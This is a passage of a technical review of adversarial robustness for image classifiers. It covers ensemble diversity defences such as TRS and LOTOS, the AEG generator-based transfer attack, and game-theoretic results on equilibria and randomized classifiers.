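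The 55.0% accuracy also depends on the attacker using ordinary networks as surrogates. When the surrogates were ensembles trained with DVERGE, accuracy fell to 26.7%. Accuracy with gradient alignment loss fell to 9.2% in the equivalent test, so DVERGE was still more accurate.

An ensemble can have low transfer between its members and still be easy to attack as a whole. The three-member DVERGE ensemble nearly eliminated transfer at a budget of 0.03, yet kept only 2.2% accuracy when a white-box attacker targeted all the members together at the same budget. The example with perpendicular gradients predicts this kind of gap, because a joint attack in that example needed only a moderately larger budget.

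Results from different layers support the same point. Attacks transferred less between members when distillation used only deep layers rather than shallow ones, but the shallow layers made each member more robust by itself. Under transfer attacks, the ensemble distilled from an early block of layers kept 50.7% accuracy, and one distilled from a late block kept 32.8%. Choosing a layer at random gave 51.0%.

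Separation was also uneven across pairs of members. With five members and a limit of 0.07 on the distilled images, most pairs were well separated, but 79% of the successful attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth, and 48% of those on the fourth also fooled the second. Raising the limit to 0.07 from 0.05, the value used for the five-member results in the table, improved accuracy under transfer attacks from 57.2% to 66.5% but lowered white-box accuracy at 0.01 from 48.9% to 42.3%. Yang and colleagues suspected that the poorly separated pairs caused this drop but left the explanation to future work.

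DVERGE's loss may permit such pairs because it sums each member's losses on images from all the others. A member can have a high loss on images from one other member and still have a low total. An average transfer rate hides such pairs in the same way. In the earlier example, an attacker would need a budget of about 1.39 to win a majority vote against five members with perpendicular gradients. If two of them had identical gradients, 1.13 would be enough, because one direction would fool both.

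### TRS: why the angle is not enough

*TRS* (2021), short for Transferability Reduced Smooth ensemble, gives a theoretical reason why separating gradients can fail. Two decision boundaries can zigzag along the same horizontal line in 45° slopes, one rising wherever the other falls. The boundaries and their gradients are then perpendicular at almost every point, but a short vertical step past the zigzag crosses both boundaries. This is possible only if the gradients change direction over very short distances.

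The paper therefore adds a condition on smoothness. A member is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla L(x_1)-\nabla L(x_2)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2 .$$

At $\beta = 0$ the gradient is the same everywhere, and the first-order calculation is exact.

The paper then bounds the probability that an attack transfers, meaning that both members are right on the clean image and both give the attacker's chosen wrong label on the attacked one. Let $S_{\max}$ be the largest cosine between the two members' gradients over all images and labels, and $B$ the greatest length of either gradient. Then

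$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The numerator adds the members' average losses on clean images. The term $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either member has for the chosen wrong label on a clean image, so it is high when both members confidently reject that label.

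The square root comes from the same geometry as the earlier example. It is 1 for aligned gradients and 0.707 for perpendicular ones, so making aligned gradients perpendicular reduces the factor in brackets by only 15%, from 2 to 1.707. Suppose the average clean losses are 0.05 each, $\ell_{\min}=4$ and $\varepsilon B=1$.

| Gradients | $\beta\varepsilon^2$ | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
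| Aligned | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| Perpendicular | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Perpendicular | 2 | 34% |
| Aligned, half as long | 0.5 | 4.0% |

In this case, halving the length of the gradients has a larger effect than making them perpendicular. Strong curvature in the loss removes most of the guarantee.

There is also a lower bound, which depends on the smallest cosine $S_{\min}$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha)-(\eta_1+\eta_2)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_1(1-\alpha)}{c_2+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_2+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} .$$

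Here $\alpha$ is the largest probability that the attack fails on the member it was made for, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the members' error rates on clean images. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, one for each member, compare the change in loss needed to reach the wrong label with the length of the gradient, and include a correction for curvature. As the gradients become more alike, the square root shrinks and the bound rises.

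The lower bound is too loose to predict actual transfer rates. If the two members are copies of the same network, every successful attack on one also fools the other. But the bound is zero or negative in this case, because $c_1$ takes the largest value over all images and $c_2$ the smallest, so $c_1$ is at least as large as $c_2$. The upper bound gives a better reason to control smoothness along with the angle.

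### Training for smoothness

For each pair of members, TRS adds two terms to the classification loss:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_i,g_j)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla L(f_i(\hat x),y)\|_2+\|\nabla L(f_j(\hat x),y)\|_2\Big).$$

Because the similarity term uses an absolute value, it is lowest when the members' gradients are perpendicular. Gradient alignment loss instead favors opposite gradients, which *TRS* argues would make the members contradict each other rather than merely differ.

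The other term penalises large gradients, which tends to make the loss smoother. A PGD search finds the point near the image where the gradients are largest, and training then shrinks them there. This is also a min-max problem, but the inner search looks for steepness instead of a wrong label.

An experiment on MNIST separated the effects of the two terms. The last column uses one of the self-tuning versions of PGD from AutoAttack.

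| Training | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 | Self-tuning PGD, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 71.7% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 35.7% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| DVERGE | 95.8% | 69.2% | 26.1% |
| TRS, similarity term only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, gradients shortened only at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 25.4% |
| TRS, complete | 95.6% | 93.0% | 82.8% |

With only the similarity term, the ensemble withstood many one-step attacks but no PGD attacks. Shortening the gradients at the image helped considerably, and searching the area around it helped more. The paper reports that the smoothness term contributed slightly more than the similarity term and that both were necessary. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making each member harder to fool rather than from differences between members.

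The results on CIFAR-10 were less one-sided. TRS kept 50.5% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE, but under FGSM at 0.02, DVERGE kept 63.8% and TRS 44.2%. Under transfer attacks at 0.06, TRS kept more than 25%, while every other ensemble kept less than 6%.

The MNIST budgets in the table are at most half the usual 0.3. The elastic-net attack, which does not limit the largest pixel change, also reduced TRS's accuracy on MNIST to 1.4% at its stronger setting.

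### Comparing gradients layer by layer

Instead of smoothing the loss, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, compared more gradients. Their pairwise adversarially robust loss adds up the outputs of a hidden layer, takes the gradient of this sum with respect to the image, and penalises the cosine between two members' gradients. It does this for several layers and every pair of members:

$$\sum_{i<j}\;\sum_{h}\cos\Big(\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_u f_{i,u}^{h}(x),\; \nabla_x \sum_u f_{j,u}^{h}(x)\Big),$$

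where $u$ runs over the outputs of layer $h$. The idea is that a network's loss gradient depends on all its layers, so making the early layers differ should make the loss gradients differ too.

An ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks with the penalty on the first seven convolutional layers kept 15.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD transfer attack at 0.07, compared with 9.7% for DVERGE and 7.6% for gradient alignment loss. Under FGSM, DVERGE was slightly more accurate, at 28.9% compared with 28.4%. Penalising only three layers raised clean accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5% but weakened the defence. Alam and colleagues also found that the members' early layers became less similar, but only attacks can test whether such internal differences give the members different weaknesses. They described the ensemble's white-box robustness as still quite low.

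### The Lipschitz trade-off

TRS uses smoothness to reduce transfer. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) found that a related property, a small Lipschitz constant, has a side effect. A function has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ if its output never changes by more than $\Lambda$ times the change in its input. A small constant makes a network harder to fool because a small change to the image can't move the output far. Researchers usually obtain one by clipping each layer, which limits how much the layer can stretch any input.

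They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks with tighter and tighter clipping. Each network became more robust, but a larger share of the successful attacks on one network also fooled another. They argue that tight clipping leaves the networks fewer ways to solve the task, which makes their decision boundaries similar.

They supported this with an inequality. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two members' average losses on clean images, and $R_1'$ and $R_2'$ their losses on images attacked through the first member. If both losses have Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, an attack within $\varepsilon$ can change each by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$, so

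$$|R_1'-R_2'| \;\le\; 2\Lambda\varepsilon + |R_1-R_2| .$$

A smaller $\Lambda$ forces the two losses closer together. This doesn't show that more attacks transfer, because both losses may be low, with both members still correct. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore experimental.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured transfer only among attacks that had already fooled the first member, whereas the bounds in *TRS* concern the share of all images on which both members fail. For example, if attacks fool the first member on 90 of 100 images and both members on 45, the transfer rate is 50%. If clipping reduces those counts to 40 and 28, the transfer rate rises to 70% even though the members fail together on fewer images, so clipping can make members more alike and still improve the ensemble.

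In tests with attacks from separately trained surrogates, clipping raised the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 30.3% to 35.2%. The trade-off limits this gain but does not cancel it.

### How LOTOS responds

LOTOS (layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles) keeps the clipping and adds a diversity term that acts on the layers' weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some input directions more than others. The most stretched directions, called the top singular vectors, are a natural choice for an attacker. LOTOS trains each member to respond weakly to the directions that another member stretches most.

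For matching layers with matrices $A$ and $B$, whose top singular vectors are $v_1^A,\dots,v_k^A$ and $v_1^B,\dots,v_k^B$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big[\max\big(0,\|A v_i^B\|_2-m\big)+\max\big(0,\|B v_i^A\|_2-m\big)\Big].$$

The weights $w_i$ give the most stretched directions at least as much importance as the others, and $m$ is the response allowed before the penalty applies. At $m=0$, the penalty vanishes only if each layer has zero response to the other's top directions. A smaller $m$ reduced transfer further but made the individual members less robust, so the trade-off between the two remains.

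For convolutional layers, a single direction per layer was enough. Using 15 instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than one percentage point, and using 20 or more made training worse. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved that, in a simplified convolutional layer, suppressing the top direction also limits the response to the next few.

Applying the penalty only to the first layer worked almost as well as applying it to every convolutional layer. The first-layer penalty can be used in ensembles of different architectures because the first layer of every network receives the same image. It reduced transfer in an ensemble of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DLA, another convolutional network.

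With three members, LOTOS improved only slightly on clipping alone. In the surrogate test above, it reached 36.3%, which was 1.1 points higher than clipping and 6.0 points higher than ordinary training. The advantage over clipping was much larger with more members. In a separate test with different baselines, going from three members to nine raised accuracy from 32.2% to 45.1% with LOTOS, but only from 26.4% to 27.5% with clipping alone and from 16.4% to 17.0% with ordinary training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) restates the trade-off and presents LOTOS as an addition to other diversity methods.

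Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues combined LOTOS with TRS, using the default settings of both. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had 30.8% accuracy under transfer attacks with TRS alone, 35.9% with clipping added and 41.5% with LOTOS added. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, LOTOS raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by more, from 73.3% to 67.2%.

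## A generator trained to fool a whole class of models, 2020

The diversity methods so far either used no attacker during training or computed a new perturbation for every image. In Adversarial Example Games (AEG), Bose and colleagues used a neural network, called the generator, as the attacker. Earlier work had also trained generators, but usually against a fixed, pre-trained surrogate, as *FACL-Attack* (2024) notes. In AEG, the surrogate is continually trained to resist the generator. Bose and colleagues wanted a stronger transfer attack, but the same game also trains a classifier on attacked images.

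### An attacker without queries

A perturbation crafted on one surrogate model may exploit a quirk of that model and fail on others. Bose and colleagues therefore looked for attacks that work on every model the target could be. Their attacker knows a class of models $\mathcal F$ that contains the target, has data similar to the target's training data, and can train a representative classifier from $\mathcal F$, but cannot inspect or query the target. The class can be as narrow as the target alone or as broad as all DenseNets.

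They call this setting NoBox. Tramèr and colleagues had already defined a similar attacker, who knows the target's architecture and training procedure but sends no queries. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses "no-box" more strictly, for an attacker who also lacks the training data and has only a few images that the target probably classifies correctly. A reviewer of Bose and colleagues' paper pointed out that a company may guard its training data more closely than its model, so the difference matters in practice.

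### The objective

The generator $g$ takes an image $x$, its true label $y$ and a random input $z$, and returns an attacked image within the budget $\varepsilon$. The game is

$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ref}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on attacked images, and the second is its loss on clean reference images, weighted by $\lambda$. The loss has no diversity term. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the classifier predicts the true class.

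Let $V$ be the value of the game, meaning the lowest total loss that any classifier in $\mathcal F$ can reach against the best generator. Every possible target $f$ then satisfies

$$\text{loss on attacked images} \;\ge\; V - \lambda \times \text{loss on clean images}.$$

The guarantee is strongest for targets that classify clean images well, which are the ones worth attacking. Without the second term, the generator would also have to be trained against classifiers that classify attacked images correctly but fail on clean ones. Bose and colleagues report that a non-zero $\lambda$ was essential for the most effective attacks. However, the guarantee is about average loss, which can be high because of a few very confident mistakes even if most answers are right.

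### When the order of play does not matter

In this game the attacker commits first and the classifier responds. Adversarial training has the opposite order. Bose and colleagues proved that both orders give the same value under these assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is, and so is the distance that defines the budget.
- The class $\mathcal F$ is convex, so the average of any two classifiers in it also belongs to it.
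- The generator can be any function that respects the budget, including one that randomises.

A small example illustrates the last two. Suppose the attacker has two perturbations, A and B. One classifier gives the true label 10% probability under A and 90% under B, and a second classifier does the reverse. The table shows the cross-entropy when both sides play optimally.

| Attacker | Classifiers | Attacker commits first | Classifier commits first |
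|---|---|---|---|
| May randomise | May be averaged | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Must pick one perturbation | May be averaged | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| May randomise | Must be one of the two | 1.20 | 2.30 |

In the first row, the attacker picks A or B with equal probability, the averaged classifier gives the true label 50% in both cases, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If the attacker must always use A, the defender switches to the second classifier, so the generator needs a random input. If the defender can't average the classifiers and must commit to one first, that classifier always has a weakness the attacker can exploit.

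The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of attacked images it produces. The expected loss is linear in that distribution. The set of these distributions is convex, because a generator that switches randomly between two others produces a mixture of their distributions. Ky Fan's minimax theorem therefore applies and gives a Nash equilibrium.

Reviewers of the paper questioned this proof. One objected that the expected loss is concave in the distribution but not in the generator. That doesn't undermine the result, because maximising over generators and maximising over their distributions give the same value. But the reviewer was right that the assumptions fail for deep networks, and Bose and colleagues state that they do not prove the result for such networks. The class of ResNet-18 networks, for example, is not convex, because a single ResNet-18 usually cannot compute the average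 of two others' outputs. A generator network of fixed size also cannot produce every allowed attack.

In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) narrowed this gap by showing that one larger network can approximate an average of several smaller ones. But their approximate minimax theorem assumes a payoff that is linear in both players' models, and cross-entropy is not linear in the classifier's output.

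### The hardest data to classify

The best generator also has an interpretation that does not mention a target. For a distribution $p$ of labelled images, Bose and colleagues define the $\mathcal F$-entropy as the lowest loss that any classifier in the class can reach on it:

$$H_{\mathcal F}(p) = \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

With $\lambda=0$, the best generator turns the images into the data that are hardest for the model class to classify. With $\lambda>0$, it instead makes a mixture of attacked and clean reference images as hard as possible to classify, with attacked images making up a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the mixture.

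Adding classifiers to $\mathcal F$ can only lower this minimum. An attacker who knows less about the target must allow for a larger class, and so gets a weaker guarantee. The best attack also depends on the class. Bose and colleagues tested this on points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The best attack on linear classifiers moved all the points in a crescent by the same amount, while the best attack on classifiers built on polynomials of degree three or five pushed the tips of the crescents towards each other.

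*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) later proved that, with two classes, certain attacks are the strongest possible against every classifier that minimises the worst-case loss. This might help explain why attacks transfer between classifiers.

### The linear case

For linear classifiers with two classes, the equilibrium has an exact solution. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the classifier compute the score $w\cdot x$, with loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. The attacker wants to lower $y\,w\cdot x$. The best way to do so is to move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight:

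$$g^*(x,y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

This lowers $y\,w^*\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w^*\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The classifier's best response is therefore the $w$ that minimises the average of

$$\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

The attack shifts every image in a class by the same amount, so the class mean also moves towards the decision boundary. Suppose images have two pixels, the class means are $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(-0.5,-0.2)$, and each class scatters equally in all directions around its mean. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ both weights of $w^*$ are positive, and the attack moves the means to $(0.4,0.1)$ and $(-0.4,-0.1)$. This removes a fifth of the difference between the means in the first pixel and half in the second. No linear classifier does better than $w^*$ on the shifted data, so the attack works against all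 linear classifiers.

The solution requires every entry of $w^*$ to be nonzero, and the example shows why. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, changing the second pixel by the full budget would move the two means past each other, and a classifier could then use that pixel with the opposite sign. The attacker does better to change it by only 0.2, which makes the means equal and leaves the pixel with no information.

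### The generator and its training

The generator consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder summarises the image and assigns probabilities to $K$ categories, where $K$ is the number of classes. The generator then draws one category at random using these probabilities, and this category may correspond to a wrong label that the attack targets. The decoder turns the summary, the category and the true label into a perturbation, and a final layer scales it to fit the budget. A random draw has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the generator can choose among at most ten perturbations for a given image, far fewer than the theory allows.

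Both networks train with ExtraAdam, an optimiser from Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. It addresses a problem visible in a very simple game, where one player picks a number $\theta$ to minimise $\theta\varphi$ and the other picks $\varphi$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is at zero for both. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, they circle the equilibrium and drift away from it:

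$$\theta_{t+1}^2+\varphi_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(\theta_t^2+\varphi_t^2).$$

With extrapolation, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the point they both reach, and applies that gradient from the original point. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for $\eta<1$. With $\eta=0.1$, a hundred ordinary steps increase the distance by 64%, while a hundred extrapolated steps reduce it by 39%.

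ExtraAdam combines this with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. It raised the Inception score of one GAN on CIFAR-10 from 6.05 to 6.38, but it has no proof of convergence.

In each round, Bose and colleagues updated the generator on the same batch until it fooled the classifier, up to a limit of 20 updates, and then updated the classifier. They found that adversarially training the classifier, for instance on PGD examples, consistently produced the strongest attacks, because a more robust classifier gave the generator a better signal. The most effective version of AEG therefore also relies on an image-by-image search.

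### Transfer between architectures

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The attacker had the target's training data but, in most pairings, used a different architecture. The baselines were 100-step attacks on a fixed surrogate. The strongest was usually DI, which adds momentum to many-step FGSM and randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The table shows the targets' error rates, which were between 6.8% and 13.1% without an attack.

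| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DI | 77.4% | 90.2% | 74.0% | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-18 | AEG | 93.8% | 97.1% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | DI | 61.1% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 71.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | AEG | 93.7% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| VGG-16 | DI | 65.1% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
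| VGG-16 | AEG | 97.5% | 96.1% | 85.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Wide ResNet | DI | 68.3% | 88.5% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Wide ResNet | AEG, first version | 40.8% | 70.6% | 98.5% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Wide ResNet | AEG, new version | 86.2% | 94.1% | 81.1% | 93.1% | 89.2% |

With the first three surrogates, AEG led on every target, sometimes by more than 30 points. With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, the first version did worse than DI on all five targets. The new version did better on three of them, but the error rate it caused on other Wide ResNets fell from 98.5% to 81.1%.

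AEG's advantage was also small when the attacker knew the architecture but had different training data. AEG fooled ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for DI, and the two tied at 89.5% on MNIST. In a similar test with the full training data, DI reached 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and AEG reached 98.5%.

These comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from the game. The baselines used one fixed surrogate, while AEG's surrogate changed throughout training, which exposed the generator to many classifiers. One reviewer suggested the simpler alternative of training several models and attacking them all together. Bose and colleagues did not include this among their baselines.

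### Attacks on defended models

Bose and colleagues also attacked single classifiers trained with the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which uses attacks from frozen models. For each CIFAR-10 target, the training attacks came from two networks with architectures different from the target's. The table shows error rates for each target, including the rate for the best of four baselines. The last row is for the PGD-trained network published by Mądry and colleagues.

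| Target | Clean images | Best baseline | AEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen-model attacks | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| Wide ResNet, frozen-model attacks | 12.8% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| DenseNet-121, frozen-model attacks | 21.5% | 31.3% | 41.4% |
| Inception v3, frozen-model attacks | 14.8% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| PGD-trained network | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

AEG added 20 to 37 percentage points to the clean error of the four models trained on frozen-model attacks. The defence still helped, since AEG caused errors above 80% on most undefended networks. But the first three models had looked much safer under the older attacks. This fits the theory behind frozen-model training, which guarantees protection only against attacks similar to those used in training. On MNIST, AEG caused errors of 50.0% to 86.7% on four models trained this way, all with clean errors below 2%. Bose and colleagues had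 the resources to train only one defended model per architecture, so differences between architectures may be due to chance.

The PGD-trained network lost only 8.7 points of accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had done more damage to such a network by running plain PGD on a robust copy, which produced 35.8% error at nearly the same budget. Bose and colleagues used non-robust source models, so the choice of source model may matter more here than whether the attacker uses a generator or a search.

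A later survey, *SoK* (2024), compares AEG's results on these five defended models with those of white-box attacks on other defended models and finds them about equally damaging. AEG's five error rates average 42.5% (the survey prints 47.5%), and the white-box attacks averaged about 42%. But four of AEG's five targets had much weaker defences than the white-box targets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how close transfer attacks come to white-box ones.

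### The game as a defence

With an unrestricted generator, the classifier at the equilibrium minimises its worst-case loss plus the clean-data term, as in ordinary adversarial training with some clean images added. In practice, it learns to resist only the perturbations that one generator produces. Bose and colleagues did not measure its robustness to other attacks and left robust training to later work. A test of that robustness would also need to separate the generator's effect from that of the PGD examples.

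Other work has also trained classifiers against learned attackers, but with different games. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues used a very simple attacker, a single perturbation shared by all images. Their training took about twice as long as ordinary training, and a variant that needs less computation made it practical on ImageNet. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) trains a noise generator jointly with a classifier. The classifier also trains on noise from saved copies of earlier generators, to prevent the forgetting seen in GANs. At intervals, training stops and a new generator replaces the old one, a step the paper describes as crucial.

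*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) uses a generator that turns random numbers into perturbations without taking the image as input, and reports robustness comparable to the best adversarial training of the time. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports better accuracy on clean images and robustness to a range of attacks. Neither method trains a classifier with AEG's objective, so the defence Bose and colleagues suggested remains largely untested.

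### Later games on ImageNet

Bose and colleagues also left ImageNet to later work, and two attacks have since applied similar games to it. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) uses almost the same game, but without a generator. For each batch, the method adjusts the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss while adjusting the surrogate's weights to lower it on both attacked and clean images, then restores the original weights. It also learns a good starting point for the attack.

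With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it raised the success rate of a strong momentum attack on the three ImageNet models of Tramèr and colleagues from 23.1% to 33.3%, from 20.9% to 29.4%, and from 14.0% to 20.1%. The learned starting point may account for much of this gain. In a separate test on models that label every pixel of a street scene, adapting the surrogate strengthened the attack on transformers but slightly weakened it on convolutional networks, which resembled the surrogate.

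The other attack comes closer to the subject of ensembles. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, train a generator against two live classifiers, $D_1$ and $D_2$. The classifiers learn to label clean images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on attacked ones. The generator tries to make both return a chosen wrong label $t$ and to reduce their disagreement:

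$$\text{generator: } \min\; L(D_1(x'),t)+L(D_2(x'),t)+d, \qquad \text{classifiers: } \min\; L(D_1(x),y)+L(D_2(x),y)-d,$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $d$ is the average distance between the classifiers' outputs on attacked images. The reasoning is that an unknown target can differ from the surrogate only as much as two accurate classifiers can differ from each other. If even classifiers trained to disagree give the same wrong label, the target probably will too. Two networks can underestimate the largest possible disagreement, so this is not a guarantee.

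This method, called M3D, uses a learned attacker, several classifiers that train alongside it and an explicit disagreement term to produce attacks. The classifiers never learn to label attacked images correctly, and M3D uses their disagreement to train a generator that can overcome it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, M3D had the highest average success rate of the generator-based attacks.

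## Why the training game may not settle, 2020 onwards

Bose and colleagues proved that their attack game has an equilibrium, but only for players far more flexible than real networks. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may never reach it, and the classifier at the equilibrium may not be very robust. Published results on these points seem to conflict, mainly because they apply to different kinds of attackers and classifiers.

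### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, analysed a two-class game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker moves each image within the budget. If the attacker faces no penalty for changing images, this game can have a trivial pure equilibrium. Suppose the images are points on a line and the two classes form overlapping bell curves. The attacker moves every point towards the decision boundary by the full budget, and the best boundary stays where it was. Many of these moves achieve nothing, because the point is already mislabelled or the budget is too small to change the classifier's answer.

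Pinot and colleagues therefore penalized the attacker for changing images, either by a fixed amount per altered image or by an amount that grows with the distance moved. The attacker then changes an image only if the change will fool the classifier. Under the fixed penalty, the attacker moves every cat close enough to the boundary onto the dog side. The strip just inside the cat region then contains no cats, so any points in it are dogs. The defender's best reply is to classify the strip as dog, but then the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues proved that this game has no pure equilibrium under either penalty.

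A deterministic classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error may still exist. The theorem only rules out a stable pair, in which the classifier and the attack are each the best reply to the other. Pinot and colleagues also conclude that an attacker who must commit before seeing the classifier, as in a transfer attack, always does worse than one who can tailor the attack to it, but the theorem does not quantify the difference.

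### Two classifiers that fail alone

If no single classifier is stable, the defender can choose one at random for each image. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, illustrate this with three points on a line. Half of the data have the label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, which answer +1 when their score is positive:

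$$f_1(x) = -x-\tfrac12, \qquad f_2(x) = x-\tfrac12.$$

Without an attack, each classifier mislabels one of the outer points, a quarter of the data. The table shows what the attacker can do.

| True label | Move | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | From 0 to −1 | Wrong | Right |
| −1 | From 0 to 1 | Right | Wrong |
| +1 | From −1 or 1 to 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

Against either classifier alone, the attacker can fool it on every point, so its adversarial risk (its error rate under the best attack) is 1. If the defender picks $f_1$ or $f_2$ with equal probability, points with the label +1 are still always wrong. But each point at 0 has to move one way or the other, and either move fools only one of the classifiers. The risk is therefore

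$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

The attacker also needs to randomise. If the points at 0 always moved to 1, the defender could always use $f_1$ and cut the risk to 1/2. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each of these points, both classifiers have a risk of 3/4, and so does any mixture of them. Neither player can then gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a mixed equilibrium between the attacker and these two classifiers.

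Meunier and colleagues proved a much more general result. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers and $Q$ a distribution of attacked images that respects the budget. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition,

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

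The order of play therefore makes no difference, and an approximate mixed equilibrium always exists. An exact one exists if some $\mu$ attains the lowest value, as it always does when the set of classifiers is finite. Unlike the theorem of Bose and colleagues, this result doesn't require a convex class of classifiers, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities whatever the classifiers are. It therefore applies to ordinary neural networks. But it doesn't give the number of networks the defender needs, and an equilibrium guarantees only the lowest risk the defender can achieve, which is still 3/4 in the three-point example.

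### Random choice, averaging and voting

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a random choice helps. For each image, they take the share of members that the attacker can fool one at a time and subtract the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin game in which each player has to guess the other's choice. The risk of the random choice is then

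$$\text{average risk of the members} \;-\; \text{average gap}.$$

In the three-point example, the members' average risk is 1. The gap is 1/2 at the point 0 and zero at the other two points, so its average is 1/4, which again gives a risk of 3/4. This reduction in risk is the theoretical argument for having several classifiers with different weaknesses. If one perturbation always fools every vulnerable member, the gap is zero and the defender does at least as well by always using the best member.

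Averaging $f_1$ and $f_2$ differs from choosing one at random. Their average is −1/2 everywhere, so the averaged classifier always predicts −1. Its adversarial risk is 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the random choice, but it makes twice as many errors on clean data.

This is an instance of a general result for two classes. Suppose an ensemble answers +1 when more than a share $\alpha$ of its members do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the risk of the random choice equals the average risk of these voting rules as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, so at least one of the rules has a risk no higher than that of the random choice. In the example, the rules with $\alpha$ below 1/2 have a risk of 1, and the others have a risk of 1/2.

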